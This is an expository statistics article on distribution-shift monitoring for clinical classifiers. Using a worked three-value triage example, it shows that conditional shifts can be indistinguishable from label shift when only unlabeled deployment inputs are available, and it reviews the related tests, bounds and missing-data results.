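# Conditional shifts that no test on unlabeled deployment inputs can detect

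## Label shift and what can be seen without outcome labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its developers fit it to past cases whose true class they know. Users then apply it to new cases, which may differ from the old ones, and statisticians call any such difference distribution shift. Users want to notice a shift early, usually before anyone knows the true classes of the new cases, so they compare the new inputs, or the model's outputs on them, with the old. But the inputs within a class can change so that the overall mix of inputs looks exactly as it would if only the frequencies of the classes had changed, and no amount of unlabeled data can then distinguish the two explanations.

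### Monitoring ahead of the outcomes

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that scores lung-cancer patients and then releases them without review, flags them as urgent or defers them to a clinician. The outcome of interest is the patient's status after two years, so nobody can check this month's releases against outcome labels until then.

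Sometimes waiting for outcomes does not help either, because a clinician who acts on a model's advice may change the outcome that would have served as the label, a problem that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises for clinical settings. If a flagged patient is treated and stays well, nobody learns whether the flag was right. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that establishing the correct labels by hand takes more expert time than hospitals can spare, so the study uses radiology reports instead and extracts the findings from them with language models.

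*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed labels affect drift detection. In its simulated deployment, 300 cases arrive each day, and the model's precision (the share of its positive calls that are correct) falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that tracks precision fires soon after the decline begins if labels are instant, several steps late if they take a week, and not at all if they take a month. The simulation covers only about 33 days, so the detector had little chance to fire with a month's delay. But the paper considers a year's delay the most realistic for mental-health outcomes, and a model could do considerable harm in that time.

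Little monitoring happens in practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has since asked for methods for managing performance drift, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that in November 2026 ECRI, a healthcare nonprofit, was looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI-enabled devices after deployment. In December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how these devices perform in real use.

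Until outcomes arrive, the people who monitor a model have two sets of data. The source data, which developers used to build the model, consist of inputs x and their classes y, drawn from a distribution p. The target data come from deployment and are drawn from a distribution q, but only their inputs are visible. Monitors can run the model on these inputs, but its outputs are functions of x, so they carry no information about y beyond what is in x.

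### Three ways for the data to change

The class prior, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of cases that belong to a class, written p(y) in the source and q(y) in the target. The class-conditional distribution, written p(x|y) in the source and q(x|y) in the target, is the distribution of inputs among cases of one class, such as the distribution of X-rays among pneumonia patients.

Under *label shift*, the priors change while every class-conditional distribution stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the usual medical example. Developers train a pneumonia model in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. This is label shift if the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before and has only become more common. The assumption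 suits problems in which the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Season and patient selection are common reasons for a change in prevalence (*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, 2026).

The proportion of malignant cases can differ greatly between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases at Emory University were malignant, 36 of 78 at Duke, and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older, so it is doubtful that malignant masses look the same in all three groups.

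*Covariate shift* is the reverse assumption: the input distribution changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a model might predict how a dermatologist grades a skin lesion by eye, as benign, suspicious or malignant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that the image causes the label in this case. If the clinic starts to see older patients, the mix of images changes, but a given image still receives the same grade.

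In a *conditional shift*, at least one class-conditional distribution changes, so the label shift assumption fails. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes such changes to differences in populations, imaging devices and clinical protocols. Castro and colleagues use the term manifestation shift for cases where the disease itself takes a different physical form, and say it cannot be corrected for without strong assumptions about the nature of the change.

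Conditional shift can also arise, less obviously, from a change in the mix of a disease's causes. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* observes that what varies between hospitals is really the prevalence of these causes. Suppose that pneumonia is mostly bacterial in August and mostly viral in January, and that the two kinds look different on an X-ray. Then the X-rays of pneumonia patients as a group change with the season, even though each kind of pneumonia looks the same as before. The standard illustration of label shift would then not be label shift, which requires the distribution of X-rays among patients with the disease to stay the same.

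Usage of "conditional shift" varies. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), an early treatment, uses the term only for changes that leave the class priors fixed. A wider sense, which also covers changes in which the priors move, is more useful for monitoring, because someone monitoring a model has no independent way to know that the priors stayed fixed.

### The mixture equation

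Whatever has happened, the law of total probability splits the target input distribution by class:

q(x) = Σ q(y) q(x|y), with the sum over all classes y.

Label shift permits one substitution. Because q(x|y) equals p(x|y) for every class,

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y).

The labeled source data give p(x|y), the unlabeled target inputs give q(x), and only the priors q(y) remain unknown. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) describes source and target inputs as mixtures of the same components in different proportions. The mixture set contains every input distribution that some choice of proportions can produce.

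For example, a triage test returns a low, middle or high value. Among healthy people the three values occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and among ill people with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the source data 20% of patients are ill.

| Value | Healthy | Ill | Source inputs | Target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

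The source column follows from the two before it. For example, the share of low values is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The target column gives the shares the monitor records after deployment. Let π be the unknown target prevalence. Under label shift, the share of low values must be 0.6(1 − π) + 0.1π, or 0.6 − 0.5π, and setting this equal to 0.40 gives π = 0.4. Solving 0.1 + 0.5π = 0.30 for the high values also gives π = 0.4. So if label shift holds, prevalence has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

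Under label shift, the priors are identifiable if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that the observable distributions determine the priors uniquely. To see why, suppose two sets of priors, a(y) and b(y), both satisfy the mixture equation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives Σ [a(y) − b(y)] p(x|y) = 0 for every x. Linear independence means that such a sum can be zero for every x only if all its coefficients are zero, so a and b are identical. With two classes, the distributions are linearly independent whenever they differ.

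*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves this result and shows that uniqueness can fail without independence. Uniqueness fails in the triage example if we add a third class, "mildly ill", with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, exactly halfway between healthy and ill. A population of only mildly ill people then has the same input distribution as one that is half healthy and half ill, so assuming label shift is not enough to tell the two populations apart from their inputs.

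The estimates depend on the assumed type of shift as well as on the data. In the source, a patient with a high value has a 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 chance of being ill. Under label shift, that chance rises to 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 in the target. Under covariate shift, it would stay at 0.6, and the chances for low and middle values would stay at 0.04 and 0.2. Averaging these three chances over the target inputs gives a prevalence of 0.256, compared with 0.4 under label shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that either assumption, once made, determines a unique q(y|x) from the unlabeled inputs.

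### Black-box shift estimation

One can solve the mixture equation by hand for three possible inputs, but not for X-rays, because estimating the full distribution of images within each class takes far more data than anyone has. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem with black-box shift estimation, which replaces the input with the model's prediction. The method treats the classifier f as a fixed function and uses only its output ŷ = f(x).

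The output depends on the class only through the input. If p(x|y) stays the same, the distribution of outputs within each class must stay the same too, so that q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). The mixture equation therefore holds for outputs as well:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y).

The numbers p(ŷ|y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of each true class. Held-out source data give an estimate of this matrix, and counting predictions on the target inputs gives q(ŷ). This leaves a system of linear equations with one unknown per class. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the solution as the inverse of the confusion matrix times the vector of predicted-class frequencies.

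If the triage model flags a patient as ill when the value is high, it flags 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. In the target it flags 30% of all patients, so 0.1(1 − π) + 0.6π = 0.30, and π is again 0.4. The raw flag rate matched the true prevalence in the source (both were 20%), but it is ten percentage points too low in the target. Lipton and colleagues suspect the same problem in their pneumonia model, whose 5% flag rate in January probably understates the outbreak. Epidemiologists used this correction long before machine learning researchers did, and the 2018 paper cites Buck and Gart's 1966 work on screening tests as a forerunner.

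Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that the confusion matrix has an inverse. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated. A model that flagged only middle values would have a confusion matrix with no inverse, since it would flag 30% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and its flag rate would be the same at any prevalence. The error bound in the 2018 paper grows as the matrix's smallest singular value shrinks, which means the matrix is closer to having no inverse.

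Reducing an input to a predicted class also discards information. Garg and colleagues show that black-box shift estimation and the mixture equation for x are both instances of a scheme in which any function of the input can replace the input. In their experiments, a maximum-likelihood method that uses the model's calibrated probabilities had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than black-box shift estimation, and they attribute the difference to information lost in the confusion matrix.

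### Checking whether any mixture fits

Lipton and colleagues also use the classifier's predictions to detect shift. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the priors have changed exactly when the frequencies of the predictions have changed, so a standard two-sample test on the predictions is enough to detect the change. They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing a fraction of the examples of one digit. The false alarm rate stayed at the intended level, and with half of that digit's examples removed, the test detected the shift more often than a leading test on the raw images. Label shift held by construction in this experiment, because the experimenters created the shift by resampling whole classes.

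A consistency test instead checks whether the unlabeled target inputs, or the model's outputs on them, fit *some* mixture of the source classes. The inputs can change a great deal and still pass. In the triage example, the flag rate rose from 20% to 30%. A detection test would pick up that change given enough cases, but the new rate still passes the consistency test.

An appendix to the 2018 paper describes one version, which weights each source case by the estimated ratio q(y)/p(y) for its class and compares the reweighted source inputs with the target inputs. In the triage example, the weights are 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the ill and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the healthy. Reweighting changes the source shares from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which match the target shares exactly. For images, the comparison uses a kernel two-sample statistic, which measures the distance between two samples.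 Under label shift, that distance should be no larger than sampling error.

It is worth working out what the test can catch here. Any mixture of the two classes has the form (0.6 − 0.5π, 0.3, 0.1 + 0.5π). Healthy and ill people produce middle values equally often, so no change in prevalence can move the middle share away from 0.30. The low and high shares may go up and down together with π, and the test will attribute whatever they do to prevalence, provided that the low share stays between 0.1 and 0.6. Target inputs of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 would fail, since no value of π yields a middle share of 0.40. (The confusion matrix would return a prevalence of 0.3 for them all the same.)

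The middle share in a sample will rarely be exactly 0.30. A test's level is the largest probability with which it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is the probability with which it rejects a false one. With 1,000 target patients and known source distributions, a test at the 5% level rejects when the sample's middle share falls outside roughly 0.27 to 0.33. If the true share were 0.32, the test's power would be a little under 0.3. More patients would raise the power toward 1.

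Adding more patients would not, however, help detect a change that leaves the middle share at 0.30. Lipton and colleagues propose their check as a test of whether label shift is a good approximation. A large discrepancy is evidence against that, but a small one does not rule out conditional shift. Determining whether conditional shift has occurred requires labels from the target, such as those from the labeled audit in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026).

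## Why the inputs cannot tell a prior change from a change within the classes

### Three worlds behind one set of inputs

In the triage example, label shift with a prevalence of 0.4 explains the target inputs. Other explanations fit them just as well but imply different numbers of ill patients and a different accuracy for the classifier, which flags high values.

The table divides the target population by value and true class in three possible worlds. In the first, label shift holds. In the second, covariate shift holds, so patients with low, middle and high values are ill with probabilities 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, as in the source. In the third, the test has stopped working, perhaps because of a spoiled reagent, and every patient is ill with probability 0.4 whatever the value.

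| Value | World 1: healthy | World 1: ill | World 2: healthy | World 2: ill | World 3: healthy | World 3: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.384 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| High | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.744 | 0.256 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In every world, the healthy and ill shares add up to 0.40 for low values, 0.30 for middle values and 0.30 for high values, and the monitor measures only these totals.

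The classifier is right about healthy patients with low or middle values and about ill patients with high values. Its accuracy was 84% in the source, and it is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 78% in the first world, 80.4% in the second and 54% in the third. So a rise in the flag rate from 20% to 30% could mean that the classifier has become modestly less accurate or that it has become useless. In the third world, a flagged patient is no more likely to be ill than anyone else, and calling everybody healthy would be right more often.

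The second and third worlds are both conditional shifts: the share of ill patients with high values was 0.6 in the source, but is about 0.7 in the second world and 0.3 in the third. Both shifts are invisible because the target inputs still lie in the mixture set, and the first world is the label-shift counterpart of both. Learning the true prevalence from a disease registry would reveal the shift in the second world but not in the third, where prevalence is 0.4, as in the first.

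*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* gives a continuous version of the example, with two normally distributed classes whose mixing proportions differ between source and target. In this example, any method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. The paper says that every classifier has different errors under the two shifts. This is slightly too strong, because a well-placed threshold can make the errors equal, but they generally differ.

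### Every way of assigning labels fits

Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Take any target input distribution q(x) and any rule r(y|x) that gives each input a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. Let q(x, y) = q(x) r(y|x). Summing over the classes gives

Σ q(x) r(y|x) = q(x) Σ r(y|x) = q(x),

so the unlabeled inputs fit every rule equally well.

In the triage example, a rule consists of the probabilities of illness given a low, a middle and a high value, so the possible rules fill a unit cube. The three worlds are the points (0.1, 0.4, 0.8), (0.04, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The classifier is always right at the corner (0, 0, 1) and always wrong at the opposite corner, (1, 1, 0).

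Only one point in the cube is label shift. If the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent and q(x) lies in the mixture set, a single set of priors π(y) solves the mixture equation, and Bayes' rule turns it into a single rule:

r(y|x) = π(y) p(x|y) / q(x).

A second label-shift rule would need a second solution. Every other point is therefore a conditional shift, and an invisible one.

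Further assumptions can narrow the choice without assuming label shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows some change within the classes, but only change that a function from a restricted family can describe. The target distribution is identifiable under this restriction, linear independence and a positive target prior for every class. The unlabeled inputs do not show whether the true change belongs to the family.

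### No test has power above its level

A monitor might still hope for a cleverer test than a comparison of shares. The following argument covers all of them.

A test is any procedure φ that takes the data and returns a probability of rejecting label shift. The probability may be 0 or 1, or something in between if the procedure tosses a coin. Its data are a labeled sample from p(x, y) and n unlabeled inputs from q(x), so its overall chance of rejecting is

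P(reject) = E[φ(source sample, target inputs)],

where E is the average over all such samples. This average depends on p(x, y) and q(x) and on nothing else. In particular, q(y|x) does not enter.

A test of level α rejects with the same probability under an invisible shift and under its label-shift counterpart, because the two have the same p(x, y) and the same q(x). The counterpart satisfies label shift, so this probability, which is the test's power against the invisible shift, is at most α.

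The proof holds for any sample size. With a hundred patients or a hundred million, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm at most 5% of the time in the third world, and it raises false alarms at the same rate in the first. Using the model's confidence scores or internal features instead of the raw inputs does not help, because φ may already compute any function of the inputs. Recording a new variable for each patient, such as age, can help, because it becomes part of x and may reveal a shift that was undetectable before. The proof still applies to any shift that remains undetectable from the larger x.

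*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) calls a problem "untestable" if no test has power above its level against any alternative. In a well-known example, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that nobody can test, without further assumptions, whether two continuous variables are independent given a third. Label shift is also a statement of conditional independence, because it says that the input, given the class, does not depend on whether the case comes from the source or the target. But here the obstacle is the missing labels. With labels on both sides and only a few classes, a monitor could compare the inputs class by class. Even without labels, label shift is untestable only against invisible shifts.

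### Shifts that are almost invisible

Real changes will rarely leave the input distribution exactly in the mixture set, so it matters how quickly a test's power grows as the distribution moves away from the set. The usual measure of how far it has moved is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

For any test and any two distributions, the probability of a false alarm under one distribution plus the probability of a miss under the other is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between them. The test's power can therefore exceed its level by at most that distance. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) starts from this inequality.

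Let d be the distance from q(x) to the nearest member of the mixture set. One can draw inputs from the two distributions in pairs that agree except with probability d, so n pairs all agree except with probability at most nd. The labeled source sample has the same distribution in either case and adds nothing. Hence

power ≤ α + nd.

Suppose the share of middle values in the target is 0.301 instead of 0.300, so that d = 0.001. By this bound, a test at the 5% level needs at least 750 patients to reach a power of 0.8. In practice, a standard test of the middle share would need about 1.6 million. The bound is much closer to the number actually needed when the change produces inputs that never occur in the source. One such input is enough to rule out label shift, and with d = 0.001, about 1,600 patients give an 80% chance of seeing one.

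Larsson and colleagues also prove that a test whose power exceeds its level by more than ε exists exactly when the two hypotheses are more than ε apart, provided the distance takes in all mixtures of the distributions in each hypothesis (and, technically, certain limits of those mixtures). *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example of why mixtures matter. Under the null hypothesis, a number is uniform between 0 and 1. Under the alternative, it is uniform on either the lower or the upper half. Each alternative is far from the null, yet no test on a single observation has power above its level against both, because an equal mixture of the two is the null. A single test meant to catch every visible shift may therefore do worse than the distance to each shift suggests.

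### Refutable but not confirmable

Econometricians describe this asymmetry with the terms "refutable" and "confirmable." *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (Liao, 2020) uses definitions that Breusch gave in 1986. An assumption is refutable if some distribution of the observable data could never arise under it, and confirmable if some distribution of the observable data could arise only under it.

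Target inputs can rule out label shift but cannot confirm it. In the triage example, label shift could never produce target shares of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. But whatever the target inputs are, a lottery like the one in the third world could have assigned their labels. Every class would then have the input distribution q(x), which is compatible with label shift only if the source classes all have the same input distribution. Label shift is therefore never the only possible explanation for the target inputs, however well they fit a mixture of the source classes.

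Unlabeled target inputs cannot refute covariate shift if every target input also occurs in the source, which is its usual support condition. The source probabilities p(y|x) are one of the rules in the cube, and every rule in the cube fits the target inputs. For example, the shares of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 that refute label shift are compatible with covariate shift at a prevalence of 0.244. Inputs that never occur in the source would violate the support condition, but they would not show that p(y|x) has changed for any other input. Refuting label shift is therefore not evidence for covariate shift, which would have fit the inputs either way.

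Liao proves a general version of the power result. If cases outside the null hypothesis can produce the same observable distribution as cases inside it, no test can both control its false alarms and detect every violation with certainty as the data grow. Liao also points out that an assumption may be irrefutable only because of what the researcher can observe. Suppose a theory predicts that both players in a game will choose the same action. Detecting a violation requires seeing both players' choices. Target labels play the same role here as the second player's choices.

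*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* recommends first stating which kind of shift is assumed in a deployment, and accepts label-free methods when a verified assumption determines what they need to estimate. This is sound advice, but verifying an assumption of label shift or covariate shift requires evidence other than the unlabeled inputs.

### How far a pass should raise belief in label shift

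A pass is still worth something, because it makes visible violations less likely. Suppose a monitor starts with a probability of 0.6 for label shift, 0.2 for an invisible shift and 0.2 for a visible one. The test rejects a true label shift 5% of the time at any prevalence, and it misses 10% of visible shifts. Invisible shifts pass exactly as often as label shift does, that is, 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability of label shift is

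(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.78 ≈ 0.73.

The invisible shifts now have a probability of 0.24 and the visible ones less than 0.03. A perfect test would miss no visible shifts, which would remove the last term from the denominator and raise the probability of label shift to 0.57/0.76 = 0.75. No test can raise it further, because testing leaves the odds of label shift against an invisible shift at three to one. A second pass on fresh inputs brings the probability to 0.748, and later passes bring it closer to 0.75.

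A failure has a much larger effect. It lowers the probability of label shift from 0.6 to 0.14.

The calculation uses only the fact that the inputs passed the test. The inputs also imply a particular prevalence under label shift, and that can change the three-to-one odds. If the best-fitting mixture puts the prevalence of a rare disease at 0.9, label shift becomes hard to believe even though the fit is perfect. But this judgment depends on prior knowledge of the disease, so two people with different expectations about prevalence would draw different conclusions from the same inputs.

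A few labels can be enough to distinguish between the worlds. In the first world, 80% of flagged patients are ill, compared with 40% in the third. If a clinic follows up ten randomly chosen flagged patients and finds four of them ill, that result is about 46 times as likely in the third world as in the first.

### The target labels as missing data

Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem as one of missing answers. If the source and target cases are combined into one dataset, the target labels are the missing answers, and the important question is why they are missing.

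If a label's absence does not depend on its value once the input is known, statisticians call it missing at random, or ignorable. In that case p(y|x) is the same for complete and incomplete cases, which is covariate shift. Under label shift, absence depends on the label, because prevalence differs between the two groups, but not on the input once the label is known. Miller and Futoma (2023), in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, show that an existing missing-data method, the auxiliary proxy variable framework, relies on the same assumption, which they call the stable-proxy assumption.

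Such a proxy is also called a shadow variable. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers' assessments were missing, possibly because of what the teachers would have said, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's report probably agrees largely with the teacher's assessment. Among children whom teachers would assess the same way, the parent's report is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. The parent's report corresponds to the input x and the teacher's assessment to the label y.

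Miao and colleagues show why the assumption is useful by counting unknowns and equations. If the outcome and the shadow variable each take two values, there are five unknown probabilities and five equations, and the solution is unique. If the outcome takes three values and the shadow variable two, there are eight unknowns and only seven equations, and the solution need not be unique because three distributions over two values can't be linearly independent. The triage example, with two classes and three values, has seven unknowns and eight equations. The extra equation requires the middle share to stay at 0.30, and it is the only one the consistency test can check.

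Miller and Futoma's propensity coherence score compares two estimates of the probability that a case with a given input belongs to the incomplete group. One is made directly from the inputs, and the other assumes label shift. With equally large source and target samples, both estimates in the triage example are 0.44 for low values, 0.5 for middle values and 0.6 for high values. The score therefore indicates perfect agreement in all three worlds, including the one in which the test has stopped working. Miller and Futoma accurately describe the score as a measure of consistency with label shift, and they recommend sensitivity analyses alongside it.

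Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, warn that their goodness-of-fit tests for the statistical models used with shadow variables have good power against some departures from those models but not all. A different test might catch some of the departures that theirs miss, but no test on the same data can detect an invisible shift.

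A theorem by Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, covers the move from the first world to the second. They take any fitted model in which missingness depends on the missing values, keep everything it implies about the observed data, and replace only the distribution of the missing values given the observed ones. The new model treats the values as missing at random and fits the observed data equally well. Where one variable is always present and the other sometimes missing, the replacement copies the pattern among the complete cases. In the triage example, 4% of target patients with low values, 20% of those with middle values and 60% of those with high values get the label "ill", which is the second world. Every label shift therefore has a covariate-shift counterpart, as long as the target contains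 no new inputs. A covariate shift has a label-shift counterpart only when the target inputs lie in the mixture set.

Molenberghs and colleagues apply the theorem to a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. Many respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they would vote or whether they favored independence. The share of yes votes is 0.694 if all the missing answers are counted as "no" and 0.904 if they are all counted as "yes". In an earlier analysis, nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 0.741 to 0.892. Several of the models fit the observed answers perfectly but gave different predictions for the missing ones.

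The plebiscite result was 0.885. The four best-fitting models all have the same missing-at-random counterpart, whose estimate was 0.892, and Molenberghs and colleagues take this closeness as support for using missing-at-random models as the main analysis. But one survey is weak support for a general policy, and the vote, not the fit to the survey, showed which estimate was better. For a classifier, the equivalent of the vote is the true outcomes, which the monitor does not yet have.

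### Two recent tests that use some target labels

Two papers from 2026 propose tests for settings where some target labels do arrive. Both tests are based on betting. They keep a running score that grows when the data contradict the null hypothesis, and they reject the null hypothesis once the score passes a threshold, which is 20 at the 5% level. The user may check the score at any time without raising the false alarm rate.

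Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, combine small labeled batches with unlabeled inputs to test whether the share of positive cases has risen. A rejection alone is evidence only that the data do not follow the null distribution. To interpret it as a change in p(y), they assume label shift, meaning that p(x|y) has stayed fixed, and the test does not check this assumption.

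In one application, Tenzer and colleagues compare the accuracy of two language models on mathematics problems. The label is whether an answer is correct, and the input is the verdict of a third model acting as judge. They note that label shift holds here if the judge is equally accurate for both models. Their simulations suggest that even a small departure from this condition could matter. In one simulation, the input is positive for 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and the test has to detect a rise in the share of positive cases from 50% to 52%. If a judge with these error rates became slightly more lenient and accepted 22.8% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the unlabeled verdicts would look exactly as if accuracy had risen from 50% to 52%.

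Tenzer and colleagues also studied private health insurance in California and report finding p(x|y) unchanged between 2017 and 2019. This analysis is possible because the census data contain the labels for both years.

In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) tests a correction that the user has fixed in advance, for example from domain knowledge. The correction is a weight w(y), the supposed ratio of target to source prevalence for each class. Each time a labeled target case arrives, the test multiplies a running score by the ratio of the corrected model's probability for the true label to the original model's. The null hypothesis is that the original model's probabilities are right. Rejecting it means that the corrected model has predicted better, but Choi warns that this does not show the weight is exactly correct. The false alarm guarantee depends on the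 original model being well calibrated. In simulations where the true variance was twice what the model assumed, the false alarm rate rose from about 3% to 36%.

The word "confirmation" in the title could still mislead, because the test can confirm a label-shift correction even when the label-shift assumption is false. Each factor in the score equals w(y)/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ w(y) p(y|x). Its logarithm is log w(y) − log Z(x), where the first term depends only on the label and the second only on the input. The average growth of the score therefore depends on the target prevalence and the target inputs, but not on how labels are paired with inputs.

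The first and third worlds agree in both respects. The weights from the triage example are 2 for the ill and 0.75 for the healthy. With these weights, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.072 per patient in either world and reaches the threshold after roughly 41 labeled patients. In the third world, the newly confirmed model gives flagged patients an 80% chance of being ill, but the true figure is 40%. The monitor could help expose this error by using the same 41 labels to compare the inputs within each class.

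## How to construct a shift that leaves no trace in the inputs

The four constructions below could plausibly happen in a clinic, unlike most invisible shifts. In the triage example, each leaves the input probabilities at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so a monitor who assumes label shift will conclude that prevalence is 0.4 and accuracy is 78%.

### Changes that cancel

Start from the label-shift world and write down the share of all patients who have each value and class. Choose a number h(x) for each value, add it to the ill share and subtract it from the healthy share. The totals can't change, and if the numbers sum to zero, neither can prevalence. With h = (0.08, −0.04, −0.04), the shares become:

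| Value | Ill before | Ill after | Healthy before | Healthy after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Dividing the new ill shares by 0.4 gives q(x|ill) = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The classifier's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, falls from 0.6 to 0.5. It also flags 17% of healthy patients instead of 10%, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The chance of illness no longer rises steadily with the value, since it is now 30% for a low value and 27% for a middle one.

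This could happen if ill patients began taking a drug at home that lowers their values, while a harmless infection raised the values of healthy people.

The only limit on h is that no share may become negative. Accuracy changes by twice h(high), because an ill patient who leaves the high group goes from correctly flagged to missed, and the healthy patient who takes their place goes from correctly passed to a false alarm. Here h(high) can range from −0.24 to 0.06, so accuracy can range from 30% to 90% while the inputs and the prevalence stay the same.

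Some procedures enforce exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence if it came from two unrelated causes. Suppose the laboratory moves its cut-offs every month so that 40% of results are low, 30% middle and 30% high. Then anything that lowers the results of ill patients pushes some healthy patients into a higher group. Any preprocessing step that forces each batch of inputs into a fixed overall distribution has the same effect.

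If h does not sum to zero, prevalence changes by the sum. With two classes, this more general recipe produces every invisible shift, including the three below, but the choice of h then gives little information about the cause.

### Mixing the classes

Now let a quarter of ill patients produce values like those of healthy people. The distribution among the ill becomes

q(x|ill) = 0.75 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) + 0.25 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.225, 0.3, 0.475),

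and healthy patients stay as they were. From the inputs alone, the healthy-looking quarter counts as healthy, so the monitor's estimate is three quarters of the true prevalence. An estimate of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a true prevalence of 0.533. Sensitivity is 0.475 and accuracy about 67%.

Such a shift could have many causes. Patients may start coming to the clinic on the first day of illness, before the disease affects the test result. A new strain may not affect the substance the test measures. Doctors may also widen the definition of the illness to include carriers without symptoms, in which case no patient's body has changed.

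A change in who falls ill can also produce a shift that leaves no trace in the inputs. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) models a disease whose frequency changes differently across age groups, while the symptoms of ill people of a given age stay the same. Suppose the disease does not affect the triage test in old people, and the source data contained hardly any old people who were ill. If the disease then spreads among the old, ill people as a group look healthier on the test, although ill people of any given age test the same as before.

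Following up only the flagged patients would be misleading here. The monitor predicts that 80% of them are ill, and the follow-up would find 84%, which would make the classifier look better than expected. The harm is among the patients the classifier passes, 40% of whom are ill instead of the expected 23%. A follow-up of fifty of these patients would find about 20 ill instead of 11. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* describes a similar problem, in which a method succeeds on average but not within every class.

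The general recipe replaces each class with a mixture of the source classes. If a fraction a of the ill look healthy and a fraction b of the healthy look ill, a true prevalence of ρ appears as

(1 − a)ρ + b(1 − ρ).

Setting a = b = 1 swaps the classes completely. A true prevalence of 0.6 then appears as 0.4, and the classifier is right 22% of the time instead of 78%. It is hard to think of a disease that would do this, but a database with reversed outcome codes would have the same effect on any accuracy calculated from its records.

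The world with the spoiled reagent also fits the recipe, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The formula then gives 0.4 for every ρ, so the monitor's estimate would stay at 0.4 during and after an epidemic.

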